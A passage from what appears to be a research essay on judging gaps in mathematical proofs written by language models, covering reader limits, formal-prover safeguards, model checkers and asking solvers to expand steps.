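| B: one-sentence proof | 3, 4, 5 | Yes, or an equivalent | Yes | Yes | Terse proof |
| C: all six remainders | 1 to 5 | No | Not applicable | Yes | Alternative route |
| D: computer check to 10,000 | 1 to 5 | No | Not applicable | No | Gap |

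D's gap is not among the missing gold steps, so removing the unneeded steps from the count would lower D's omission rate to 0% even though the gap remains. The adjusted count therefore has to be reported with the verdict on the whole argument.

D also raises a harder problem, because the remark about remainders that would make it valid is one line long and an expert might think of it immediately. D still has a gap, since the reason it gives for its conclusion is that the program found no exceptions, which is a bad reason. A reader has to replace that reason with a better one, rather than explain why it works, as a reader of B does. An evaluator needs some limit of this kind on what a reader may supply. Otherwise, a reader who could prove the theorem alone could count even a blank page as a complete solution.

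A formal prover needs a similar limit. If it received D's 10,000 cases as premises and the theorem as its goal, it could succeed by factoring, without using the premises. One safeguard is to give it the same goal without the candidate's claims. If it still succeeds, its success is no evidence for the candidate's argument. With this safeguard, the test would be useless for a theorem as easy as this one, but it could work on harder material. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 87.9% of the individual steps in the *ProofGap* sample but only 21.4% of the exercises they came from, so it can confirm many steps in theorems it can't prove unaided.

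For ordinary written solutions, a language model would have to answer most of these questions, and naming the missing step beforehand may make its task easier. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), one model proposes possible errors in a solution and another classifies each as substantial, minor or not real. On research-level problems, the same model scored 0.68 at separating good from bad when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The comparison is loose because the model was judging different things. A list of missing gold steps could serve as the proposed errors, but the evaluator would still have to tell the model how much a reader can be expected to supply. The human graders of the Open Proof Corpus, for example, let a proof skip a small step but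 not heavy algebra.

### Asking the solver to expand a step

When a checker fills in a missing step, it shows that the step can be inferred, but not that the solver inferred it. Someone who only wants to rely on the theorem can mostly ignore this difference, but it matters a great deal to researchers who want to know whether a code interpreter displaced a model's reasoning.

Filling a hole in a proof is also much easier than finding the proof, and a model can evidently supply many steps of arguments it could not have produced. In a second test, Zhang, Tan and colleagues hid formulas in the solutions to 30 olympiad problems. OpenAI's o3 restored 52.9% of the formulas, though experts had given its own proofs for the same problems only 20.5% of the marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro restored 58.6%, and its own proofs had earned 17.6%.

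The evaluator can ask the solver to expand the step. This helps most when the answer is bad. If D's solver replied that the pattern clearly continues, that would be good evidence that the solution rested on nothing more. A good expansion also helps, because the evaluator can check an explicit argument instead of assuming that the reader can supply one.

A good expansion is much weaker evidence about the original solution, because the solver may have found the argument only after the question. Huang and Yang's system relies on models improving their solutions after the first draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used all 32,768 of its reasoning tokens on a first draft, and the drafts were generally poor. The system gave it a fresh allowance for a second pass, then asked it in later rounds to repair the faults that the checker found. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International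 Mathematical Olympiad, whereas the same model had scored 31.6% when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each problem. The final proofs don't show what the first drafts had established. Similarly, D's solver might answer a request for more detail with the remainder argument, which would make D look like a terse proof in retrospect.

When asked later, a solver can also judge its own step differently than it did while writing. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write formal logic proofs and separately judge individual inferences. The models often rejected inferences they had used in their own proofs. Asking about a step in isolation can therefore expose a mistake, but the answer is a new judgement, not a report of the earlier one.

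Nobody appears to have measured how often an expansion matches reasoning the solver had already done. As a simple control, the evaluator could give the finished solution to a fresh copy of the model, without the original working, and ask it to expand the same step. If the copy does as well, the solver's expansion is no evidence of what it had worked out before. The evaluator could also insert a false step into the solution and see how often the solver invents a justification for it. If the developer publishes the model's full reasoning, the evaluator can look for the missing step there, which is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards.
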